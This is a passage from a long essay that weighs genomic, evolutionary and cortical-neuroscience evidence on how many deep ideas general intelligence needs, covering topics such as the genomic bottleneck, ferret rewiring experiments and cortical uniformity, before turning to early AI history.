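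Genome size also doesn't tell us how many ideas the brain's design needs. The 14 lines that carry out backpropagation in Karpathy's miniature program take about 5,600 bits if they average 50 characters each. At that length, Nielsen's 125 million bits could hold 22,000 deep ideas. They could equally hold one idea and a very long list of settings that adapt it to different parts of the brain. Nielsen allows for this, suggesting that most of the bits may fine-tune minor details. A genome of 100 megabytes does rule out a design that needs a trillion separate principles, which hardly anyone proposes.

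Knowing a program's length doesn't help much in finding it, either. There are 2 to the power of 800 million possible 100-megabyte strings, and knowing the length doesn't narrow down which of them work. Evolution found one that works after trying vast numbers of organisms.

### Kurzweil, Myers and the cell

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument from the whole genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes his estimate that lossless compression would shrink the genome from 800 million bytes to about 50 million, because it is so repetitive. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes his conclusion that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". Lossless compression saves far less than he claimed, since most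 of the repeats are old copies that have since accumulated different mutations. But his 50 million bytes are close to the 63 megabytes in the table, so they are a reasonable rough estimate of functional DNA.

P. Z. Myers, a developmental biologist, rejected the whole approach in *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a reply that Gizmodo published. He argued that the brain's design isn't in the genome at all. The genome contains molecular tools, along with regulatory DNA that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain takes shape through cell interactions that biologists barely understand. DNA can't build anything without a living cell to read it. In a second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared the genome to a seed that starts a process, with many later interactions adding more information. He wrote that counting the transistors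 in an Intel processor doesn't reveal how little information is needed to create the operating systems and games that run on it.

Kurzweil and Myers agreed that nobody could work out the brain from the genome alone, and Kurzweil said he had never proposed to try. They disagreed about whether the genome's length limits the complexity of the brain's design.

Kurzweil has the better argument on that narrower point, because an interaction adds to the description length only if it brings in something that the starting state and the laws of nature had not already fixed. Growth by fixed rules can produce intricate structures without adding any bits, just as a short program can produce the digits of π. Chance does add bits, for instance when it determines exactly where a branch of a neuron ends up, but it works differently in each of two identical twins, so it can't be the source of the abilities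 they share. Experience adds far more bits, in the form of learned content, just as the games and operating systems in Myers's processor example come from outside the chip.

A fertilised egg also contains information outside its DNA, in its membranes, proteins and other structures, and a complete description would include it. But the genome encodes the proteins, and a chimpanzee's egg has much the same structures, so they are unlikely to hold the design of the human brain. In terms of Solomonoff's theory, the genome is the program and the cell is the universal machine that runs it. Changing the machine adds a constant to the program's length.

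That constant could be large for an engineer. The genome relies on chemistry roughly as Karpathy's chatbot program relies on PyTorch. A single gene's effect may depend on how a protein folds, how it spreads through tissue, and how thousands of cells respond to it. A programmer would have to write code to replace every part of this that matters to thinking. Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines leaves out this extra code, and nobody has measured how much would be needed. It would be little if thought depends on few chemical details, but if thought depends on many, Myers is right that the genome's small size is falsely encouraging.

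### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". Some animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, don't have one. A table showing which of its 302 neurons connect would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold up to 200 million. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, estimates that specifying the wiring of the human cortex alone takes at least 10¹⁵ bits, 100,000 to a million times more than the genome provides.

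This is puzzling because animals can do so much with little or no learning. Spiders build webs soon after birth, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that mice react to looming shapes and newly hatched turtles head out to sea. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size, but it doesn't give a spider the ability to spin a web. Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring and relatively little from clever learning during life. If so, a search for one general learning algorithm would miss much of what makes animals competent.

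Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can hold a specific skill. They used two neural networks, a large one that performs a task and a small one that generates the large one's weights. Each unit in the large network has a label of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. In each training cycle, the large network practises the task, the small network learns to approximate the resulting weights, and the large network starts the next cycle from that approximation. The experiment with handwritten digits ran for 500 cycles. The researchers then measured how well the large network performed with generated weights and no further practice.

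The digit-recognising network had 636,010 parameters. With random weights it was right 10% of the time, and ordinary training raised this to 98%. A generating network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced weights that scored 94% without further training. One with only 613 parameters, 1,038 times fewer, still reached 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, which kept their overall distribution but destroyed their arrangement, the score fell to chance.

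| Task | Compression | Performance before any further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% correct (98% after ordinary training) |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% correct |
| Small colour photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% correct (89% after ordinary training) |
| BeamRider, a video game | 492 times | Nearly the level of the trained network |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9 times | Close to the level reached by training |

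In BeamRider, starting performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, it declined modestly as compression increased. Uncompressed HalfCheetah networks often earned the reward in odd ways, such as sliding along on the animal's back, while compressed ones ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

The researchers had expected compression to keep the most general features of the wiring, but the evidence for that is mixed. Starting from digit-recognising weights made the network slightly slower to learn pictures of clothing. Compressed weights from the photograph task helped with pictures of house numbers as much as the full set did, despite being 92 times smaller. On the photograph task itself, the compressed networks began at a higher level but then improved at the same rate as a network with random weights, which suggests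 that this kind of bottleneck gives a network a better start rather than a better learning algorithm.

These compressions are also much smaller than the brain needs, and the tasks are much simpler. Shuvaev and colleagues note that a standard technique can remove 90% of a network's parameters with little loss, so some of the compression is easy to achieve. Their method could in principle compress networks much further, because the length of each neuron's label grows slowly with the number of neurons. Ten binary digits can label 1,000 neurons, and 34 can label the roughly 10 billion they estimate are in the human cortex. It is unknown whether a useful rule for wiring that many neurons would stay small.

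The compression ratios matter less for the number of ideas than the fact that gradient descent found the 1,973 parameters without anyone having to understand them. If the genome resembles the small network, many of its bits are content that evolution acquired by trial and error. An engineer might obtain the equivalent by training, without thousands of insights, though this could take an enormous amount of computing.

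### A larger primate brain

The six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split amount to about 240,000 generations at 25 years each, which is little time for natural selection to build many new mental mechanisms from scratch. The most obvious change in that time is in brain size. *Why Evolution Is True* puts the average chimpanzee brain at about 400 grams and the adult human brain at 1,300 to 1,400.

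The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made the comparison more exact by counting neurons. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform suspension, counts the cell nuclei in small samples, and uses those counts to estimate the total. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) reported about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, somewhat fewer than Nielsen's round 100 billion, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The total is close to what one would expect from enlarging any other primate's brain to human size. In rodents, by contrast, neurons become larger and sparser as the brain grows, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

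The human cortex has roughly two to three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. If every founding cell divided once more during development, the number would double, so in principle a few mutations could account for most of the growth. The Panda's Thumb notes that a single mutation in regulatory DNA can alter the activity of many genes, and cites evidence that differences in gene activity between humans and chimpanzees are particularly small in the brain. Yoo and colleagues list several genes found only in humans, such as *NOTCH2NL*, that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Such links need caution, because biologists once promoted *FOXP2* as the gene for language, and its apparent rapid evolution in humans turned out to be an artefact, according to Why Evolution Is True.

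Neuron counts don't fully explain differences in intelligence. The African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. That fits the idea that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons. But in 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale's neocortex has 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. Pilot whales are clever, but they have no mathematics. Either the estimate is wrong or something besides the number of neurons matters, such as how they connect, how long childhood lasts, or whether the animal has hands.

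### Birds and the five breakthroughs

Birds show that there may be more than one good design for intelligence. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and had no neocortex, the folded sheet of layers that carries out most human perception and planning. Birds still have none, and the corresponding part of their forebrain is organised mainly in clusters. Yet New Caledonian crows make tools, and in some tests ravens have chosen and kept a tool for later use about as reliably as apes. *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that crows and parrots pack their neurons very densely. A macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey has in its cortex, though the macaw's brain is far smaller.

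The bird and mammal lineages therefore arrived at similar abilities, both with high numbers of forebrain neurons. This suggests that the anatomy of the neocortex isn't essential, so a machine might not need to copy its many details. It is weaker evidence for a single shared principle. Stacho and colleagues (2020), in *A Cortex-Like Canonical Circuit in the Avian Forebrain*, found that fibres in parts of the bird forebrain form layers and columns much like those in mammals. Evolution may have found the same circuit twice, or both groups may have inherited its basis from their common ancestor, in which case birds aren't an independent test.

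Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur, has tried to count the steps directly. In *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), he divides the evolution of the human brain into five breakthroughs:

- Steering came with the first animals that had a front and a back, more than half a billion years ago. They turned towards good things and away from bad ones.
- Reinforcing came with early vertebrates, which learned by trial and error.
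- Simulating came with early mammals, which could imagine an action before taking it.
- Mentalizing came with primates, which could model minds, including their own.
- Speaking came with humans.

Four of the five breakthroughs Bennett describes happened before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If Bennett is right, Nielsen was wrong to guess that the most interesting principles lie in the DNA that humans and chimpanzees don't share.

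Five is a small number, but it depends on how finely Bennett divides the story, just as the number of ideas in a language model depends on how finely they are divided. Under reinforcing alone, he describes a method for assigning credit to earlier actions, pattern recognition, curiosity, and an internal map of space, each of which could count as a breakthrough. Bennett also lists abilities rather than mechanisms. Simulating is something mammals became able to do, and an engineer may need one new idea or twenty to build a machine that can do it. His list is better evidence about the order in which abilities arose, with movement and trial-and-error learning long before language, than about how much theory each of them requires.

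### What culture adds

Comparing an adult human with an adult chimpanzee exaggerates what the genes contribute. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks, especially learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that humans at that age differ from other apes mainly in their ability to learn what others already know.

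That ability builds up over generations. People with anatomy like ours and brains about as large lived more than 100,000 years ago without writing or algebra. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected cases of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, for example, Burke and Wills ate an Australian plant called nardoo without the full preparation that removes its poison, and both died. They were no less intelligent than the local Yandruwandha people, but they lacked knowledge that no individual could have worked out in time.

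Culture complicates the case for scaling, because a larger brain would achieve little without other people's knowledge. It also weakens the case that many ideas are missing, since much of what looks like innate human brilliance is learned rather than encoded in the genome. Language and learning from others may need special mechanisms, but the thousands of skills that people pass on don't each need one.

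### The selection effect

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a serious gap in the argument that if blind evolution could produce general intelligence, engineers should be able to do so without much trouble. Our existence may reveal very little about how hard intelligence was to evolve, because anyone who asks the question must be on a planet where it did. They would see the same thing whether intelligent life arose on every second habitable planet or on only one in a trillion trillion.

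Human existence is weak evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, and how weak depends on a dispute about probability. On one view, people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Human existence then barely helps to settle the question. On a rival view, people should favour theories under which more observers exist, which supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, and both rules have strange consequences elsewhere.

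Evidence from birds partly avoids this problem. Our own ancestors had to become intelligent for us to ask the question, but we could have asked it even if crows had not. Crows' intelligence therefore suggests that the evolution of a crow or a monkey from the common ancestor of birds and mammals was not extraordinarily improbable. Octopuses, whose line separated from ours more than half a billion years ago, extend the argument further back, although their abilities are harder to compare with those of monkeys. Neither case shows how probable the steps before the common ancestor were, or that the remaining steps to human thought were easy.

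A model by the physicist Brandon Carter, which Shulman and Bostrom also discuss, assumes that intelligence requires several steps that are each very unlikely to happen in the time available. On the rare planets where they all happen, they are scattered at random across the habitable period. If Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years and there are five such steps, the average gap is about 900 million years. The chance that the last two are less than 6 million years apart, roughly the time since the human line split from chimpanzees, is about one in 200. The human line could therefore have had one extremely unlikely step since the split, but probably not several. The model doesn't limit the number of easier steps, and a step that was nearly impossible for random mutation could be simple for an engineer who knows what to aim for.

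Language combined with cumulative culture is the natural candidate for that one lucky step. Tool use, planning and trial-and-error learning occur in several distantly related groups of animals, but only humans are known to have full language. Other lineages therefore provide no evidence of how hard language was to evolve.

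## Brain experiments: one learning method in the cortex, or many special circuits?

The length of the genome limits how much design a brain can contain, but we can't tell from this whether the brain uses one method many times or many different methods. Experiments on the brain, mostly on the neocortex, test this more directly. The human neocortex is two to four millimetres thick and has the same six layers of cells across most of its surface.

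In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of the neocortex works on one principle. He had discovered in the 1950s that neurons stacked vertically in a cat's cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch, and he took these columns to be the cortex's repeating unit. On this hypothesis, the visual cortex handles sight only because its signals come from the eyes, and it would handle sound if they came from the ears. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, estimated that a large column has about 60,000 cells and 60 million connections. At that size, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would make up fewer than 300,000 columns.

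If Mountcastle was right, a theory of human thought could be short. Once it explained how one column learns, it would explain how they all learn, and it would then need only the plan of connections between areas and an account of the rest of the brain. If he was wrong, each area might need its own theory, and there are many areas. In 2016, a team led by Matthew Glasser divided each human hemisphere into 180 of them.

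Anatomy alone can't show whether the cortex uses one learning method or many special circuits, because two circuits that look alike under a microscope may compute different things. A better test is to change the input a cortical area receives and see what develops there.

### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's group at MIT ran this test on ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. One day after birth, the researchers removed a midbrain structure that the eyes also connect to and disconnected the auditory part of the thalamus from the ears. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which still sent fibres to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex therefore received visual signals as it developed, although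 the researchers had not altered its connections with the thalamus.

*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared six of these ferrets, as adults, with 11 normal ones. In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to a line or edge at one angle, such as upright or tilted by 45 degrees. (Nielsen's *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes them as sensors for the direction light comes from, which is a different property.) Neurons that prefer similar angles lie together in patches. The patches meet at points called pinwheels, and the preferred angle goes through its whole range around each one.

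The researchers showed the ferrets striped patterns at different angles and recorded the slight changes in reflected light that accompany cortical activity. They found maps of preferred angle in the auditory cortex of all four rewired ferrets they imaged, while the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes. Individual cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex. The maps were cruder, with larger, less regular patches and 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in three normal ferrets.

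The wiring within the cortex had changed too. A tracer injected at one point marked about 12 patches of connected cells in both the normal visual cortex and the rewired auditory cortex, but only about four in a normal auditory cortex. The remaining differences might come from something inborn in the auditory cortex, or from the input, because the rerouted fibres come mostly from a different class of eye cell than the fibres that supply the visual cortex.

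A map of angles doesn't show that an animal can see with it, so the group ran a second experiment and rewired only one hemisphere. They trained ferrets to go to one side when they saw a light and to the other when they heard a sound, showing the light only to the normal hemisphere. Then they showed it to the rewired one. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that a ferret that experienced this light as sound should have gone to the sound side, but the ferrets went to the light side. They could also tell stripes of different widths apart, though less sharply than with normal vision.

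In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets used their rewired auditory cortex to detect lights. Destroying the visual part of the thalamus made little difference to the ferrets' performance, but destroying the rewired cortex left them much worse at detecting lights and no worse at detecting sounds. However, Makin and Krakauer argue that the tests never showed that the ferrets used their new map, because detecting a light doesn't require cells tuned to angles. They also quote Sur's group, who suggested that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

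Makin and Krakauer offer this as a reason to doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new function. But it also fits Mountcastle's hypothesis, because if the two areas already perform the same operations, the auditory cortex needed only a change of input. The result may not extend to the rest of the cortex, though. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which does planning and lacks some of the features that the sensory areas share.

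Other experiments on sensory areas are consistent with the ferret results. Dean and colleagues describe how Christine Métin and Douglas Frost rerouted visual signals to the touch cortex of hamsters and found cells there that responded most to particular angles and directions of movement. In 1991, Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary moved pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats. The transplants developed barrels, which visual cortex does not normally contain. Each barrel is a cluster of cells that handles signals from one whisker.

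In 2011, Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested several candidates for a single learning algorithm shared by the sensory areas. The candidates gave similar results, and none was clearly the best, according to Dean and colleagues. Many reasonable learning methods seem to produce cells tuned to edges when they learn from images, because edges are so common in the visible world. The ferret experiments therefore support the claim that a general method is enough for the first stages of perception, but they don't show which method it is or whether every area uses the same one.

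### Visual cortex in people born blind

Blindness from birth gives researchers a similar test in humans, because the visual cortex develops without its normal input. Much of the evidence comes from magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts the cortex beneath it. A 1997 study found that pulses over the visual cortex caused people blind from an early age to make errors reading Braille, but had no effect on sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. In *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007), single pulses made blindfolded sighted people see flashes, but made some blind people feel a touch on their fingers. The number of places on the cortex where a pulse produced this feeling appeared to rise with the hours they spent reading Braille each day.

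Makin and Krakauer distrust the Braille result. The magnetic pulses disrupted reading more over the visual cortex than over the part of the touch cortex that serves the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Pulses can also affect regions connected to the one beneath the coil. A stroke case described in 2000 partly avoids that problem. A woman blind from birth had read Braille expertly until strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides. She could still feel the dots but could no longer read them. She is only one patient, but her case adds to the evidence that the visual cortex plays a part in reading Braille.

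Language is a harder test of the idea that the cortex uses one learning method, because it has so little in common with sight. In *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (2011), Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they listened to speech. Their left visual cortex responded more to sentences than to degraded speech, even though the degraded speech was harder to process. The response also varied with the sounds of the words, their meanings and the way they combined into sentences. The researchers concluded that a brain region doesn't need special inborn circuits to take part in language.

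How the visual cortex responds to language also depends on when a person went blind. In *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex*, Bedny's team found that the left visual cortex responded more to sentences than to backwards speech in people born blind, but not in people who lost their sight later. The visual cortex may therefore have a general capacity for learning language early in life and lose it once vision has shaped the region.

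Another possibility is that the visual cortex of sighted people already receives some language signals, and that blindness amplifies them. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* (2023) found a response to intelligible speech in sighted people too, again stronger on the left. Makin and Krakauer explain much of the evidence from blindness this way. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, reply that amplification doesn't seem enough to explain responses that depend on the particular task and its difficulty. They also cite a correlation in people born blind between stronger responses in the visual cortex and better scores on grammar tests. Nobody has yet shown that the visual cortex performs the same computation as the usual language areas.

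Some of the cortex's organisation doesn't depend on visual experience. In blind people, an area that normally responds to moving images responds to moving sounds and touches, and an area that normally responds most to faces responds to faces they explore with their fingers. Xiao and colleagues report that connections within the visual cortex keep an approximate map of the visual field, even in people born without eyes. An inborn plan of connections seems to determine where many functions develop. This could be true even if every area used the same learning method, because the plan would determine which inputs each area learned from.

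### How uniform is the cortex?

For many years, the best numerical support for Mountcastle's idea was a 1980 study by A. J. Rockel, R. W. Hiorns and T. P. S. Powell. They counted the neurons through the full depth of the cortex beneath a patch of surface measuring 25 by 30 micrometres. In mice, rats, cats, monkeys and humans, they found about 110 neurons in every area they examined except the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many.

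Later counts did not confirm this uniformity. In 2008, Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group reported that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold among nine primate species and the tree shrew. Density also varies within a single brain. In 2010, Christine Collins and colleagues reported that primary visual cortex was the most densely packed area in all the primates they examined. The neurons differ too. Guy Elston found that typical neurons in a macaque's prefrontal cortex have more than ten times as many spines (the small bumps that receive connections) as those in its primary visual cortex.

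Such differences refute the claim that the cortex repeats an identical part, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it repeats a learning method. Cell density and spine number could be settings, like the width and depth of Karpathy's miniature network, that vary while the learning algorithm stays the same. Even if each of the 180 areas had 100 settings of ten bits each, they would take only 180,000 bits, or about 22 kilobytes, a tiny part of the roughly 100 megabytes of functional DNA.

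Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in "The cortical column: a structure without a function" (2005) that the column itself may have no function. They noted that some squirrel monkeys have well-defined columns in the visual cortex for the left and right eyes while others have hardly any, with no known difference in how well they see. Grey squirrels, which depend heavily on sight, have cells tuned to angles but no orderly map of them. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found normal tuning in a disorderly map in the ferrets. Columns and maps may be by-products of the way connections grow. If so, the column would not be the basic unit Mountcastle thought it was, but his principle could still hold, because a common learning rule could operate at single neurons and their connections.

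Since 2023, researchers have been able to compare areas by the genes that are active in each cell. Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues examined eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them, though in different proportions. The primary visual cortex again stood out, with an enlarged middle layer and some specialised inhibitory neurons (neurons that quieten others). Dean and colleagues mention another local type, the large spindle cells of humans and most apes, which occur in only a few areas, including ones involved in decisions and in noticing errors. The cortex seems to have one set of cell types in varying amounts, with a few local additions. How these differences affect computation is unknown, because gene activity identifies a cell but doesn't show how it learns.

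Wiring should be more informative. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion connections. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the same mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' responses with their connections. Neurons with similar responses were connected more often than expected by chance, both within and between areas. Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar tendency in their ferrets, in both rewired auditory cortex and normal visual cortex.

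A simple rule like this supports a common learning method. But the same map showed that different kinds of inhibitory neuron connect to different, specific targets, so even a small piece of cortex has many parts to explain. The map covers only visual areas in one mouse, so it can show how complicated the circuit is there, but not whether the auditory or frontal cortex has the same circuit.

### Localised functions and human universals

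Brain damage also provides evidence for inborn specialisation. In the 19th century, Paul Broca linked one area of the brain to producing speech, and Carl Wernicke linked another to understanding it. Both areas are on the left side in most people. Patients with damage to Broca's area often keep the meanings of words but lose sentence structure, while those with damage to Wernicke's area can produce fluent, grammatical sentences that mean nothing. If the whole cortex used one learning method, it is not obvious why these abilities would separate so neatly, or be in much the same places in nearly everyone.

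The separation is less neat than it first seemed. Dean and colleagues note that later brain scans found a wider network involved in language, including many areas that also have other functions. The locations aren't completely fixed either. Makin and Krakauer describe a person born without a left temporal lobe whose language network is in the right hemisphere. But they point out that language moves to the mirror image of its usual location, and that those areas already respond to language in people with undamaged brains. So the location of language in the cortex can vary, though apparently not much.

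A consistent location in the brain is weak evidence that a function is inborn, as reading shows. Reading activates nearly the same small patch of left visual cortex in people who use very different scripts. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so the patch can't have evolved for reading. It is presumably used for reading because it receives fine visual detail and has good connections to the language areas. Faces may be a similar case. Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys that never saw a face and reported in 2017 that they developed areas for hands but not the usual face-selective areas.

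Genes still do much to determine where specialised areas form in the cortex. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* (2017) describes the cortex as beginning as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Chemical gradients then give each region an identity, and neural activity helps form its finer structure. In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of one signalling protein to the cortex of mouse embryos, and some of the mice grew a partial second set of whisker barrels. One added signal was enough to start a specialised area, which suggests that the genetic instructions can be short even when the result is intricate.

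Nielsen's other evidence for specialisation is human universals, behaviours that appear in every known culture. His examples include music, dance, verbs, pronouns, swear words and the taboo on incest between mother and son. But a behaviour can be universal without being inborn. People everywhere cook with fire, probably because it is useful and they copy one another. Verbs could be universal because everyone needs to talk about events.

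Incest avoidance seems to be partly inborn, but the inborn part may be simple. In the early 1970s, Joseph Shepher studied nearly 2,800 marriages of people who had grown up on Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children of the same age lived together. He found none between people who had shared a group throughout their first six years. Later interviews suggest that the aversion is weaker than his result implies. Still, a rule such as "lose sexual interest in anyone you grew up with" would account for the pattern without an inborn concept of a sibling. Dean and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built social behaviour in general in a similar way, from fixed cues and an old repertoire of responses.

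### A set of reusable computations

Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean proposed a middle position in the journal *Science* in 2014. They argued that researchers had long searched for one basic cortical circuit without agreeing on what it does. In their view, the cortex holds a varied set of elementary computations, which different areas combine in different ways. Candidates included routing signals, holding an item in working memory, and keeping events in order. They compared the cortex to a type of computer chip made of many similar blocks that engineers can configure for different operations.

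This fits the anatomy about as well as Mountcastle's hypothesis does, because similar-looking blocks could carry out different computations. It also fits the ferret experiments, if the auditory and visual areas start with the same configuration. If the set has a dozen or two members, a theory of the cortex would need that many ideas, which is still far fewer than one for each area, plus an account of how they combine.

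Other work by Dean and Marblestone shows how open the question is. Two years earlier, Dean had co-written the paper arguing, with qualifications, that one algorithm underlies most of the cortex. He and his co-authors conceded that their evidence came mainly from sensory and motor areas and did not extend to language or to the control of abstract thought. Marblestone later became a leading advocate of a different view, that most of the variety is outside the cortex.

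### Learning and steering

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out the fullest version of that division in a series of essays in 2022. He splits the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, the hippocampus (which stores memories of events), the cerebellum, and most of the amygdala and striatum. He estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. At first it produces nothing useful, and it becomes competent through experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its inborn circuits produce hunger, pain, fear and social drives, and they send the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

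Genes cannot wire an inborn reaction directly to the cortical neurons that represent spiders, because learning determines which neurons those will be. Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, has described a solution. Suppose the brainstem has a crude detector that makes a child flinch when something small scuttles nearby. Each time it fires, the child's cortex is also representing a spider in its own learned way. A third circuit receives the cortex's activity and learns to predict the flinch. Eventually the learned concept of a spider is enough to set off the prediction, so the words "there's a spider on your back" cause fear even though the detector has not fired.

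An experiment on hamsters supports the claim that much instinctive behaviour doesn't depend on the neocortex. In 1981, Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton removed the neocortex of newborn hamsters, which still grew up to show the usual behaviour of their species, including play and care of their young. This also helps with Zador's puzzle about innate behaviour. If the circuits for it are mostly in older brain structures, we can infer little about how the cortex learns from how much instinct an animal has. The result may not carry over fully to humans, who depend much more on the cortex.

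The cell atlases of 2023 also fit the idea that the cortex holds one learning method and the steering subsystem holds hundreds of separate circuits. Zizhen Yao and colleagues sorted about four million cells from across the mouse brain into roughly 5,300 types. The lower parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, had many more types of neuron than the upper parts, which include the cortex. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues also found high diversity among cells in the human midbrain and hindbrain. These findings don't prove the idea, because cells that use different genes may do similar work, and many brainstem circuits control breathing, swallowing or blood pressure.

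On this account, human universals are compatible with a fairly uniform cortex. People share drives and attention to certain cues, so their general learning systems learn many of the same things. The learning subsystem may need only a few deep ideas, though probably more than one, since the hippocampus and the cerebellum have very different circuits from the cortex. Byrnes thinks that nobody has yet discovered its central algorithm. The steering subsystem may need a long list of separate rules, but a rule such as "flinch at small scuttling things" is not a deep idea in Nielsen's sense, and an artificial system doesn't need most of these rules.

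The weak point of this reasoning is how much an engineer can leave out. In 2016, Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain trains different areas on different measures of error, and that these measures change as a child grows. Human intelligence may depend on getting these training signals right, for example by making infants attend to speech before grammar, or by rewarding curiosity at the right time. Engineers would then have to rediscover those signals or find a substitute. Text written by adults may be one, because it already focuses on what people find worth attention.

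### Experiments that could separate the views

Sending visual signals to the frontal cortex of a newborn animal would be a good test of whether the cortex uses one learning method. If it does, cells in the frontal cortex should become tuned to edges, perhaps in a disorderly layout. If the cortex holds a set of different computations, they may not, however long the animal lives with the new input. A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because the signals might arrive too weakly or too late.

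Researchers could also test for a common learning method without rerouting, by comparing wiring maps of distant cortical areas. A map of mouse auditory or frontal cortex as detailed as the one of visual cortex would let them check whether the same kinds of cell connect by the same rules. If the areas differed only in the number and range of their connections, that would favour a common method with local settings. Finding circuits in one area that are missing from another would favour Marcus, Marblestone and Dean's view that the cortex uses many special circuits.

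Computer models provide a third test. If one learning rule is enough, a model that applies it to the inputs of any cortical area should develop responses like those of that area. Neural networks trained on images predict activity in the visual cortex fairly well, and language models do the same for the language areas. But networks with quite different designs often predict about equally well, much as Saxe's candidate algorithms did, so we can't yet identify the brain's method from a good match. To identify it, we would need a model that also predicts how responses change during learning.

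Researchers can test the theory of learning and steering by finding where the brain holds inborn knowledge. Stimulating one small group of neurons in a mouse's hypothalamus makes a well-fed animal eat within minutes, as the theory predicts for a drive. A complex skill that an animal performs correctly at the first attempt, without practice, using circuits in the neocortex alone would be strong evidence against the theory. Language is the most important case for general AI. If infants' cortex contained inborn machinery for grammar, beyond good connections and an interest in speech, the simple picture would be missing at least one large idea.

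## How many ideas it took to build today's systems

The history of AI is recent and well documented, unlike the evolution of the cortex. Since the 1950s, researchers have proposed several methods that they thought might be enough for general intelligence. Those methods fell short, which shows how hard it is to judge an idea by its early promise. Forecasters can still count the ideas that did lead to current language models.

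### Methods that once seemed sufficient

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon gave the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start, so the next goal is to get a new battery. The same procedure proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

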